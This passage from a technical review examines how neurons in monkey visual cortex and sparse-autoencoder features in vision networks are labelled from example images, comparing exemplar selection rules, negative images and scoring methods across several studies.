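The comparison with random photographs is harder to interpret. According to the paper's table, each neuron is scored by its best generated picture. But if fifteen random photographs were scored the same way, at least one would reach the top 5% for about 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without any rotation. The reported figure is 8.8%. Either the random photographs had fewer chances, which exaggerates the gap, or the scores reflect a typical picture instead of the best one, which would make the result more impressive. The results for the extreme 1% are safer,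 because fifteen unaltered random photographs would reach it for about 14% of neurons, far below the 84.4% and 78.9% in V4.

Descriptions meant to suppress V1 neurons tended either to work very well or to fail. Only 59.5% of neurons reached even the lowest tenth of responses, but most of those also reached the lowest 1%. Lad and colleagues suggest that too many different kinds of image may suppress a V1 neuron for one description to cover. They also suggest that words and image generators are imprecise about details such as the exact spacing of stripes. By their own account, however, that imprecision should hurt activation more, because fewer images strongly activate a neuron than suppress it, yet activation worked just as well in V1 as in V4.

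Another possibility is that the same words describe a neuron's strongest and weakest images. Karantzas and colleagues also simulated a simple cell, which responds to stripes in a particular position. Its weakest images had stripes at the same angle as its strongest ones, but with the light and dark bands shifted. A description such as "fine diagonal stripes" would fit both sets. For real V1 neurons, the strongest and weakest images also differed in other ways, so this can be only part of the explanation.

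### Do similar neurons get similar descriptions?

A description can drive a neuron to its extreme without distinguishing it from its neighbours. To test for this, Lad and colleagues measured how similar each pair of neurons' responses were and how similar their activating descriptions were. The two measures correlated at 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. With the original image captions instead of the condensed hypotheses, the correlation was still 0.36 in V4 but rose to 0.51 in V1. In V1, condensing fifteen captions into one paragraph therefore seems to lose much of what distinguishes one neuron from another. The test covered only activating descriptions, so it doesn't show whether suppressing descriptions distinguish neurons equally well.

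### A test on the twin

Lad and colleagues never showed the generated pictures to a monkey. They used the same twin to choose the original images and to score the new ones, so an error in the twin could produce a wrong description and then make it look correct. Step 5 adds to this risk because it searches for the version of a picture that gets the most extreme response from the twin, and that response may result from an error in the twin.

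Related experiments offer some reassurance. Karantzas and colleagues checked the strongest and weakest images with independently trained models, including one with a different design for V4, and the predicted responses stayed near the extremes. Recordings by Gondur and colleagues show that a model can identify photographs that suppress real neurons. However, artificial images optimised to suppress a model neuron suppressed the real one less than natural photographs did. Imagen's pictures are more natural than those artificial images, but they would still be worth testing in a living animal.

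ImageNet is another common influence, since it supplied both the screening photographs and the training images for the ResNet-50 inside the V4 twin. Gemini and Imagen were probably trained on similar pictures. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates might not hold for other kinds of images, such as scientific ones or art.

### Two extremes and the range between them

Fifteen images out of 1.2 million are the top 0.00125%, a much narrower slice than MILAN's fifteen out of 50,000. But a generated picture passes the test if it reaches the top 5%, which contains 60,000 photographs, so it can pass while activating the neuron much less than the images the description was based on. An overly narrow description can also pass. If a neuron responds to any glossy round object, pictures generated from "a dog's eye" would still activate it, and the test would not show that the neuron also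 responds to marbles and buttons.

The test also does not show what happens at intermediate activations, where La Rosa and colleagues often found different concepts. In the invented example, both a blank wall and a bowl of peas produce 20 spikes per second. Someone with both descriptions could explain why only if they also knew how excitation and suppression combine.

Karantzas and colleagues tested how well a neuron's strongest and weakest images predict its twin's responses to other images. They measured how similar each of about 200,000 computer-rendered images was to these two extremes, and predicted the response from the two similarity scores. For non-sparse V4 neurons, this explained 23% of the variation on average, compared with 4% when they replaced the extreme images with random ones. Both extremes contributed to the prediction, and a better measure of similarity might explain more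 of the variation.

Gondur and colleagues found that the extremes can be more informative than that. They trained small networks on up to 10,000 example images to predict the responses of their V4 models. With fewer than about 5,000 examples, networks trained on images from both extremes predicted responses to new random photographs better than networks trained on random images. Images from the middle of the range were poor examples. However, the networks learned from thousands of images paired with exact responses, which contain far more information than two short descriptions.

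In another experiment, people had to pick which of two images would produce the larger response. For V4 models, they did best after seeing both the strongest and the weakest images, while seeing only one set helped little or not at all. For ResNet-50 units, the strongest images alone were as useful as both sets. But Gu and colleagues found that low-activating images helped a language model make similar choices about SAE features, so the weakest images can be useful for artificial units too, even if they have no theme of their own.

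Replacing the images in this experiment with written descriptions would be a good test of Lad and colleagues' method. If people could use the two descriptions to choose correctly between images from the middle of a neuron's range, the descriptions would cover more than the extremes of that range.

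## A 2026 comparison of selection rules under one score

Lad and colleagues tested their descriptions of monkey neurons by turning them into pictures. Another way to test a description is to give it to someone who hasn't seen the unit's images and ask which new images will activate the unit. Meissen and colleagues scored labels this way while changing one step of the labelling process at a time, which makes the effect of the images much easier to isolate. Most of the methods compared so far also differ in their describers and vocabularies, so it was rarely clear how much the images mattered.

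### Faces, tissue and satellite pictures

Meissen and colleagues presented the study in April 2026 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It covers three datasets: SynthFace, with about 96,000 computer-rendered faces; Hancock, with microscope images of tissue from head and neck cancers; and BigEarthNet, with satellite pictures of ten European countries.

The units are SAE features. A vision network (DINOv3 for faces and satellite pictures, UNI2 for tissue) turns each picture into one list of numbers, and the SAE rewrites the list using about 20 active features out of 512 or 768. An average face feature is therefore active on about 4% of the 75,801 training faces, or roughly 3,000. Most SAEs have more features than the list has numbers, but these have only half as many, so their features may be broader than usual.

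GPT-4.1 described the features in all three datasets, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, also described those in the face dataset. In the standard setup, the describer sees one grid of images that activate the feature and another of random images that don't, and it must name the single concept that appears only in the first grid. Because the describer can name only one concept, the study can't show whether a wider selection of images would have revealed a secondary behaviour.

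### Scoring a label by using it

To score a label, Meissen and colleagues took up to 100 new images that activate the feature and up to 100 that don't. GPT-4.1 read the label and decided whether the concept was present in each image. Paulo and colleagues had used the same detection test for text.

The results are F1 scores. F1 combines precision *p*, the share of images marked "present" that really activate the feature, with recall *r*, the share of activating images that were marked:

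F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

The printed scores don't quite follow this formula. One poor label, "Old Wooden Interior Background", has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.55, which would give an F1 of 0.64, but the printed F1 is 0.43. The figures fit if each measure is an average of two values, one for the images that activate the feature and one for those that don't. For example, if GPT-4.1 saw an old wooden interior in 9 of the 100 activating images and in none of the others, the average precision, recall and F1 would be 0.76, 0.545 and 0.43.

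The averaging prevents labels that fit every picture from scoring well. On a balanced test, a label such as "depictions" would get an ordinary F1 of 0.67, higher than many of the mean scores in the study. Its averaged F1 would be 0.33, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The tables below give F1 as a percentage, so guessing scores 50.

Repeating the evaluation five times with different test images gave a standard deviation of 0.33 points for faces. From this, Meissen and colleagues calculate that they can detect differences as small as 0.6 points for faces, 0.9 for tissue and 0.5 for satellite pictures. Those limits are probably too small. The calculation assumes that each figure averages five runs, but they don't state this for the figures in their tables, and the repeats don't seem to include the random variation from drawing the exemplars. Two tables also give different scores, 65.0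 and 65.9, for what looks like the same setup for faces. A difference of less than about one point is therefore weak evidence.

### From one image to 24

| Dataset | 1 image | 4 images | 8 images | 16 images | 24 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| Faces, Qwen3-VL | 48.2 | 53.4 | 57.5 | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| Tissue | 64.3 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 68.1 |
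| Satellite | 63.4 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 69.7 |

More images helped on every dataset, but most of the gain came from the first eight. With GPT-4.1, going from 8 to 24 images added 1.6 points on faces, 0.2 on tissue and 1.0 on satellite pictures. By this measure, MILAN showed its describer nearly enough images (fifteen), and the problem lay more in which ones it showed.

A single image was useless for faces but fairly informative for the other two datasets. This is probably because a picture of a face can include glasses, hair, an expression and a background, and the feature could respond to any of these, while a satellite picture of open water shows little else.

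The arrangement of the images mattered about as much as their number. On faces, GPT-4.1 scored 59.9 with two grids and 56.1 with separate images. On the other two datasets, separate images were better by 1.7 points each. Qwen3-VL dropped from 59.0 with grids to 50.5 with separate images, which is no better than guessing. The prompt may have contributed, because the version for separate images still refers to what is present "on the left and missing on the right". A fair comparison of two selection rules therefore requires the same layout for both.

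In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) also tested the number of images, but for a different question. They showed GPT-5.4 an ordinary neuron's top 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 images and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. The share of neurons judged to have a single feature fell as the number of images rose, and began to settle at around 20.

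A shared feature is easy to find in two pictures, so judging neurons from a handful of images will make them look more selective than they are. Dravid and colleagues mainly wanted to compare neurons that recur in independently trained networks with neurons that don't, and the gap between those groups was stable at every number of images. The absolute shares are less reliable. Even 50 images are only the top 0.1% of the 50,000 they ranked, so a neuron that seems to have a single feature may still respond to something else at lower activations.

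Dravid and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4, after seeing a neuron's top 20 images, could pick out the images ranked 21st to 25th when they were mixed with five from the bottom half of the ranking. The model found 70% of the images ranked 21st to 25th, so about 30% didn't fit what it had learned from the top 20.

### How far down the ranking to go

For the next comparison, Meissen and colleagues drew exemplars at random from the images that activate a feature, excluding the weakest ones. At a threshold of 40, they excluded the weakest 40% and drew from the remaining 60%. The table also shows two rules that don't use random sampling. One takes the strongest images. The other, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' similarity filter, starts from the strongest images and keeps those that look most alike.

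| Exemplars | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 10 | 59.3 | 58.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Threshold 30 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Threshold 40 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| Threshold 50 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Threshold 70 | 63.6 | 66.1 | 68.2 | 70.2 |
| Threshold 80 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Threshold 90 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
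| Strongest only | 64.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Strongest, filtered | 64.2 | 64.1 | 63.5 | 64.5 |

On both tissue and satellite pictures, labels from the strongest images scored about six points lower than labels from the best threshold. The exact threshold mattered much less. On tissue, all thresholds from 10 to 90 scored between 68.2 and 69.9, and the score fell by almost five points only when the strongest images replaced the random draw.

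The 24 strongest images are a much narrower set than the top tenth. For an average face feature, they are the top 0.8% of the training images that activate it. The top tenth contains about 300 images, and 24 exemplars drawn from it can be quite varied.

Such a narrow set can consist of outliers. Meissen and colleagues describe a feature for hypochromasia, in which tissue has taken up little stain. An empty slide has no tissue to stain, so it may activate the feature more than any real example. A describer shown empty slides could reasonably write "blank background", which would correctly describe those slides but almost none of the other images that activate the feature.

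Meissen and colleagues also suggest that the strongest images are too similar to show what the rest have in common. This seems plausible for tissue, because each slide is cut into many small squares and the strongest 24 could come from a few slides. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from the first, but taking at most one square per slide would test it. The similarity filter should remove outliers, but it also makes the exemplars more alike, and it didn't improve the scores.

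For faces, labels based on the strongest fifth were better at predicting all the activating images, including the weak ones. This result is more surprising because the test images come from the whole range of activations above zero, so exemplars from the whole range might be expected to give the best labels. Meissen and colleagues point out that rendered faces contain no outliers like empty slides, which explains why a high threshold does no harm but not why it helps. Perhaps weakly activating faces show the concept so faintly that a describer can't pick it out, even though the judge can recognise it once it has a name.

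Meissen and colleagues conclude that no single configuration is best for every dataset. But a fixed threshold of 80 scores within 1.6 points of the best result in every column, while using only the strongest images scores up to 6.3 points below the best.

Every range includes the most strongly activating images, so the table doesn't show how exemplars from only the middle of the activation range would score. A threshold of 10 mixes weakly activating images with strongly activating ones, and a low score could mean that the weak images show something else or that they show nothing in particular. Separate bands, like those La Rosa and colleagues used for annotated concepts, would distinguish these two explanations.

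### Random, matched and generated negatives

Meissen and colleagues then kept the best settings and changed the images shown as negatives.

| Negatives | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Matched on SAE features | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Matched on the network's numbers | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
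| Generated | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random negatives helped on faces and satellite pictures. On tissue, the gain of 0.6 points is below the smallest difference the study could detect (0.9), and average precision and recall both fell slightly, so there is no good evidence of a benefit. Qwen3-VL gained 14 points on faces. Without negatives it was only a little better than guessing, perhaps because it named something that most of the faces share.

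Random negatives did little for the invented accordion unit, because they looked nothing like an accordion. In the face dataset, a random negative is another face with the same framing and a different hat or expression, so it works somewhat like a matched negative. Random negatives could help less on a collection as varied as ImageNet.

#### Why matched negatives did worse

The matched negatives did worse than random ones in every column, and worse than no negatives at all whenever GPT-4.1 was the describer. FALCON's search for close matches relies on the same basic idea, but Meissen and colleagues find them differently. They first *steer* a strongly activating image, which means shifting its list of numbers *z* along the feature's direction *v* until the feature reaches a chosen activation *a*\*:

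*z*\* = *z* + (*a*\* − *a*(*z*)) *v* / |*v*|²

where *a*(*z*) is the activation before the shift. The result represents an imaginary image that differs from the original only in this feature. The negative is the real image closest to *z*\*, measured either on the network's numbers or on the activations of all the SAE features.

The real image closest to the steered target may not be a negative, because it may still have a high activation. Suppose each image is represented by two numbers, *z*, and its activation is the inner product of *z* and *v*, where *v* is (0, 2). An image at (5, 3) has an activation of 6, and steering it to an activation of 1 moves it to (5, 0.5). If the dataset has two other images, at (5.2, 2.8) and (2, 0.4), the first is closer to this target, at a distance of 2.3 against 3.0. But its activation is 5.6, almost as high as the original's. The formula in the paper doesn't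 exclude such an image, though the researchers may have done so in practice.

The chosen activation also makes the task harder. For faces, it is the 90th percentile among images that don't activate the feature, so the search targets images that nearly activate it. These could easily show a faint version of the concept, and the describer would then look for something else to explain the difference. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images differing in only one concept are rare.

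Bouanani and colleagues, by contrast, got better labels from nearly every describer when they added matched negatives to the strong images. This was also true for photographs of skin lesions, where they started with eight standard diagnoses and added labels written by GPT-5.2. Labels written from strong images alone improved the correlation with activations by an average of 12.7%, compared with 35.4% for labels written with matched negatives. For one feature, the label suggested from the strong images was "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken. When the negatives were taken the same way, one method selected "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

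The retrieval method seems a likelier cause of the disagreement than the choice of test images, because Bouanani and colleagues require each negative to activate the feature less than average. Test images could matter because Meissen and colleagues appear to test labels on random images that leave the feature inactive. A rough label is enough to tell those from activating images, so a fine distinction learned from close matches wouldn't raise the score. But Bouanani and colleagues also scored labels on ordinary images, and matched negatives still helped. They didn't try random negatives, so their results can't show whether matching was worth the effort.

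#### When generated images help

To generate the negatives, Meissen and colleagues steered an image's numbers up and down and used an image generator to turn each result into a picture. Ideally, the two pictures show the same face with and without glasses. This method changes the positive examples as well as the negatives, so the last row of the table doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives.

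On faces, generated pairs scored highest with GPT-4.1, 1.3 points above random negatives, but with Qwen3-VL they scored 2.2 points below random negatives. They also scored below random negatives on tissue and satellite pictures. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of concept involved. A generator can remove a hat without changing the rest of the face, but removing "open water" from a satellite picture of a lake means replacing the whole picture, and it isn't clear what should go there instead.

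The generators are also imperfect. When the researchers turned a face into numbers, generated a picture from them and ran that picture through the network again, the new numbers had an average cosine similarity of only 0.75 with the old ones. The two pictures in a pair may therefore differ in ways unrelated to the feature. Training the generator took about three and a half days on four high-end processors, which is a lot of computation for an advantage of about one point on one dataset with one describer.

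Gu and colleagues also generated images by turning an SAE feature up and down. They added these images to their test of whether GPT-5.6-Terra can tell from example images which of two similar photographs activates a feature more. The table shows GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy for DINOv3 features.

| Images shown | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
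| Top and generated | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activating | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Generated images raised accuracy by one or two points on birds and cars but lowered it on ImageNet, except for features from another network, SigLIP 2, where they helped slightly. Real low-activating images helped considerably more in every column. This fits the results from Meissen and colleagues fairly well. Generated images can help when all the pictures show the same kind of thing, but ordinary negatives are a better place to start.

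#### Choosing a method for each feature

The averages don't show how much the results differ between features. Meissen and colleagues compared the scores from random negatives and generated pairs for each face feature and found a correlation of only 0.45. Both methods scored above 75 for 116 features, only random negatives did for 60, and only generated pairs did for 54. Neither method scored above 75 for the other 281 features, which were more than half of the total.

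Taking the better label for each feature raised the average to 72.1, compared with 67.2 for generated pairs alone. The researchers see this as a sign that the methods partly complement each other. Some of the gain may come from having two attempts, since a second random draw would also produce a better label for some features. Comparing the result with the better of two random draws would show how much the generated pairs contribute.

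### How a wrong label can score well

To check the score, Meissen and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each of 14 attributes already recorded in the face dataset, such as beards and headphones, and labelled each classifier as if it were a unit. The attributes' real names scored 88.2, labels from generated pairs 87.5 and labels from random negatives 85.2, so the describer can name a clean concept when there is one. Scores for SAE features were about 20 points lower, so many of these features probably have no short description that fits.

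Several of the high-scoring labels were still inaccurate. The unit for dark hair was labelled "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)", and the one for red lipstick was labelled "Dark/Black Lipstick". A wrong label can do well if it names something that usually appears alongside the right concept. Meissen and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions,

F1 = *c* × *φ*

where *φ* is the score the right label would get and *c* measures how often the two concepts appear together. More precisely, *c* is the share of images with the right concept that also show the wrong one, which the derivation assumes is the same in both directions. Suppose 90% of the spider webs in a dataset have a spider and 90% of the spiders are in a web. If "spider web" would score 0.95 for some feature, then "spider" scores 0.855. A researcher who saw only that score would have no reason to doubt the label.

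Such errors can be common when a describer sees only top images. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) compared labels based on a feature's top five images with labels made without any images of the feature. To make the image-free labels, they gave a vision-language model a blank white picture, added the feature's direction to the model's internal numbers, and asked what it saw. They examined the 300 features for which the image-free label most outperformed the top-image label at matching the active regions. In 125 of them, the top images led the describer to name an animal although the feature responded to the background.

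That happened when a heatmap marked the active regions but left the rest of each picture visible. When Ferrando and colleagues hid everything outside those regions, the number fell to 23 for features from one model and 19 for the other. These features were chosen because the two methods disagreed on them, so the error must be rarer overall. The features that Meissen and colleagues labelled describe a whole image and have no location to mark, so negatives are the main protection against this kind of mistake.

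For features from the Gemma 3 model, labels made without any images did worse than labels based on top images with heatmaps. In 67.5% of cases, a picture generated from an image-free label activated the feature more than a random photograph did, compared with 79.1% for labels based on top images. Showing the top images while also adding the feature's direction raised the rate to 83.8%, so the top images contribute something that adding the direction alone doesn't.

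### Other scores and other units

A different score might rank the selection rules differently. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of how interpretable vision SAEs are and found that most were only weakly or moderately related. In the last layer of a DINO network, for example, the original units scored higher than SAE features on how much the images that activate a unit resemble each other (0.060 against 0.050), but lower on how well a language model can predict a unit's activations from a written explanation (0.276 against 0.349).

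Chiaburu and colleagues wrote each explanation from five of a unit's ten strongest images and tested it on the other five plus five random ones. Because they didn't vary how the images were selected, their study helps with how to score a selection rule but not with which rule to use. Their test would also miss the main problem that Meissen and colleagues found with the strongest images. If the ten strongest images for the hypochromasia feature are all empty slides, an explanation that describes blank backgrounds would pass the test.

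In Bouanani and colleagues' results, the ranking of two methods depends on the score. Their projection method, which uses matched negatives, beat linear explanations when the test was how strongly generated pictures activate the unit. Linear explanations scored higher on correlation over real images, by 27.6 to 24.2, probably because they are fitted to the whole range of activations that this test covers.

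Meissen and colleagues tested only SAE features and the 14 attribute classifiers, so their study doesn't show which threshold is best for ordinary neurons. Because ordinary neurons are more often polysemantic, a random draw from a wide range would more often mix unrelated kinds of image. If the describer has to find one concept for all of them, the best threshold could well be higher than it was for tissue and satellite pictures. But a wide draw could be more valuable for neurons if the describer may give more than one label.

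The comparison also doesn't test how the probe dataset affects the description of a given unit. Each dataset has its own SAE, and the tissue images have their own network, so the columns in the tables describe different features. The high threshold that worked for faces might suit rendered pictures or the features that this SAE learned. One could separate these explanations by keeping the face SAE fixed and relabeling its features from ordinary photographs of people.
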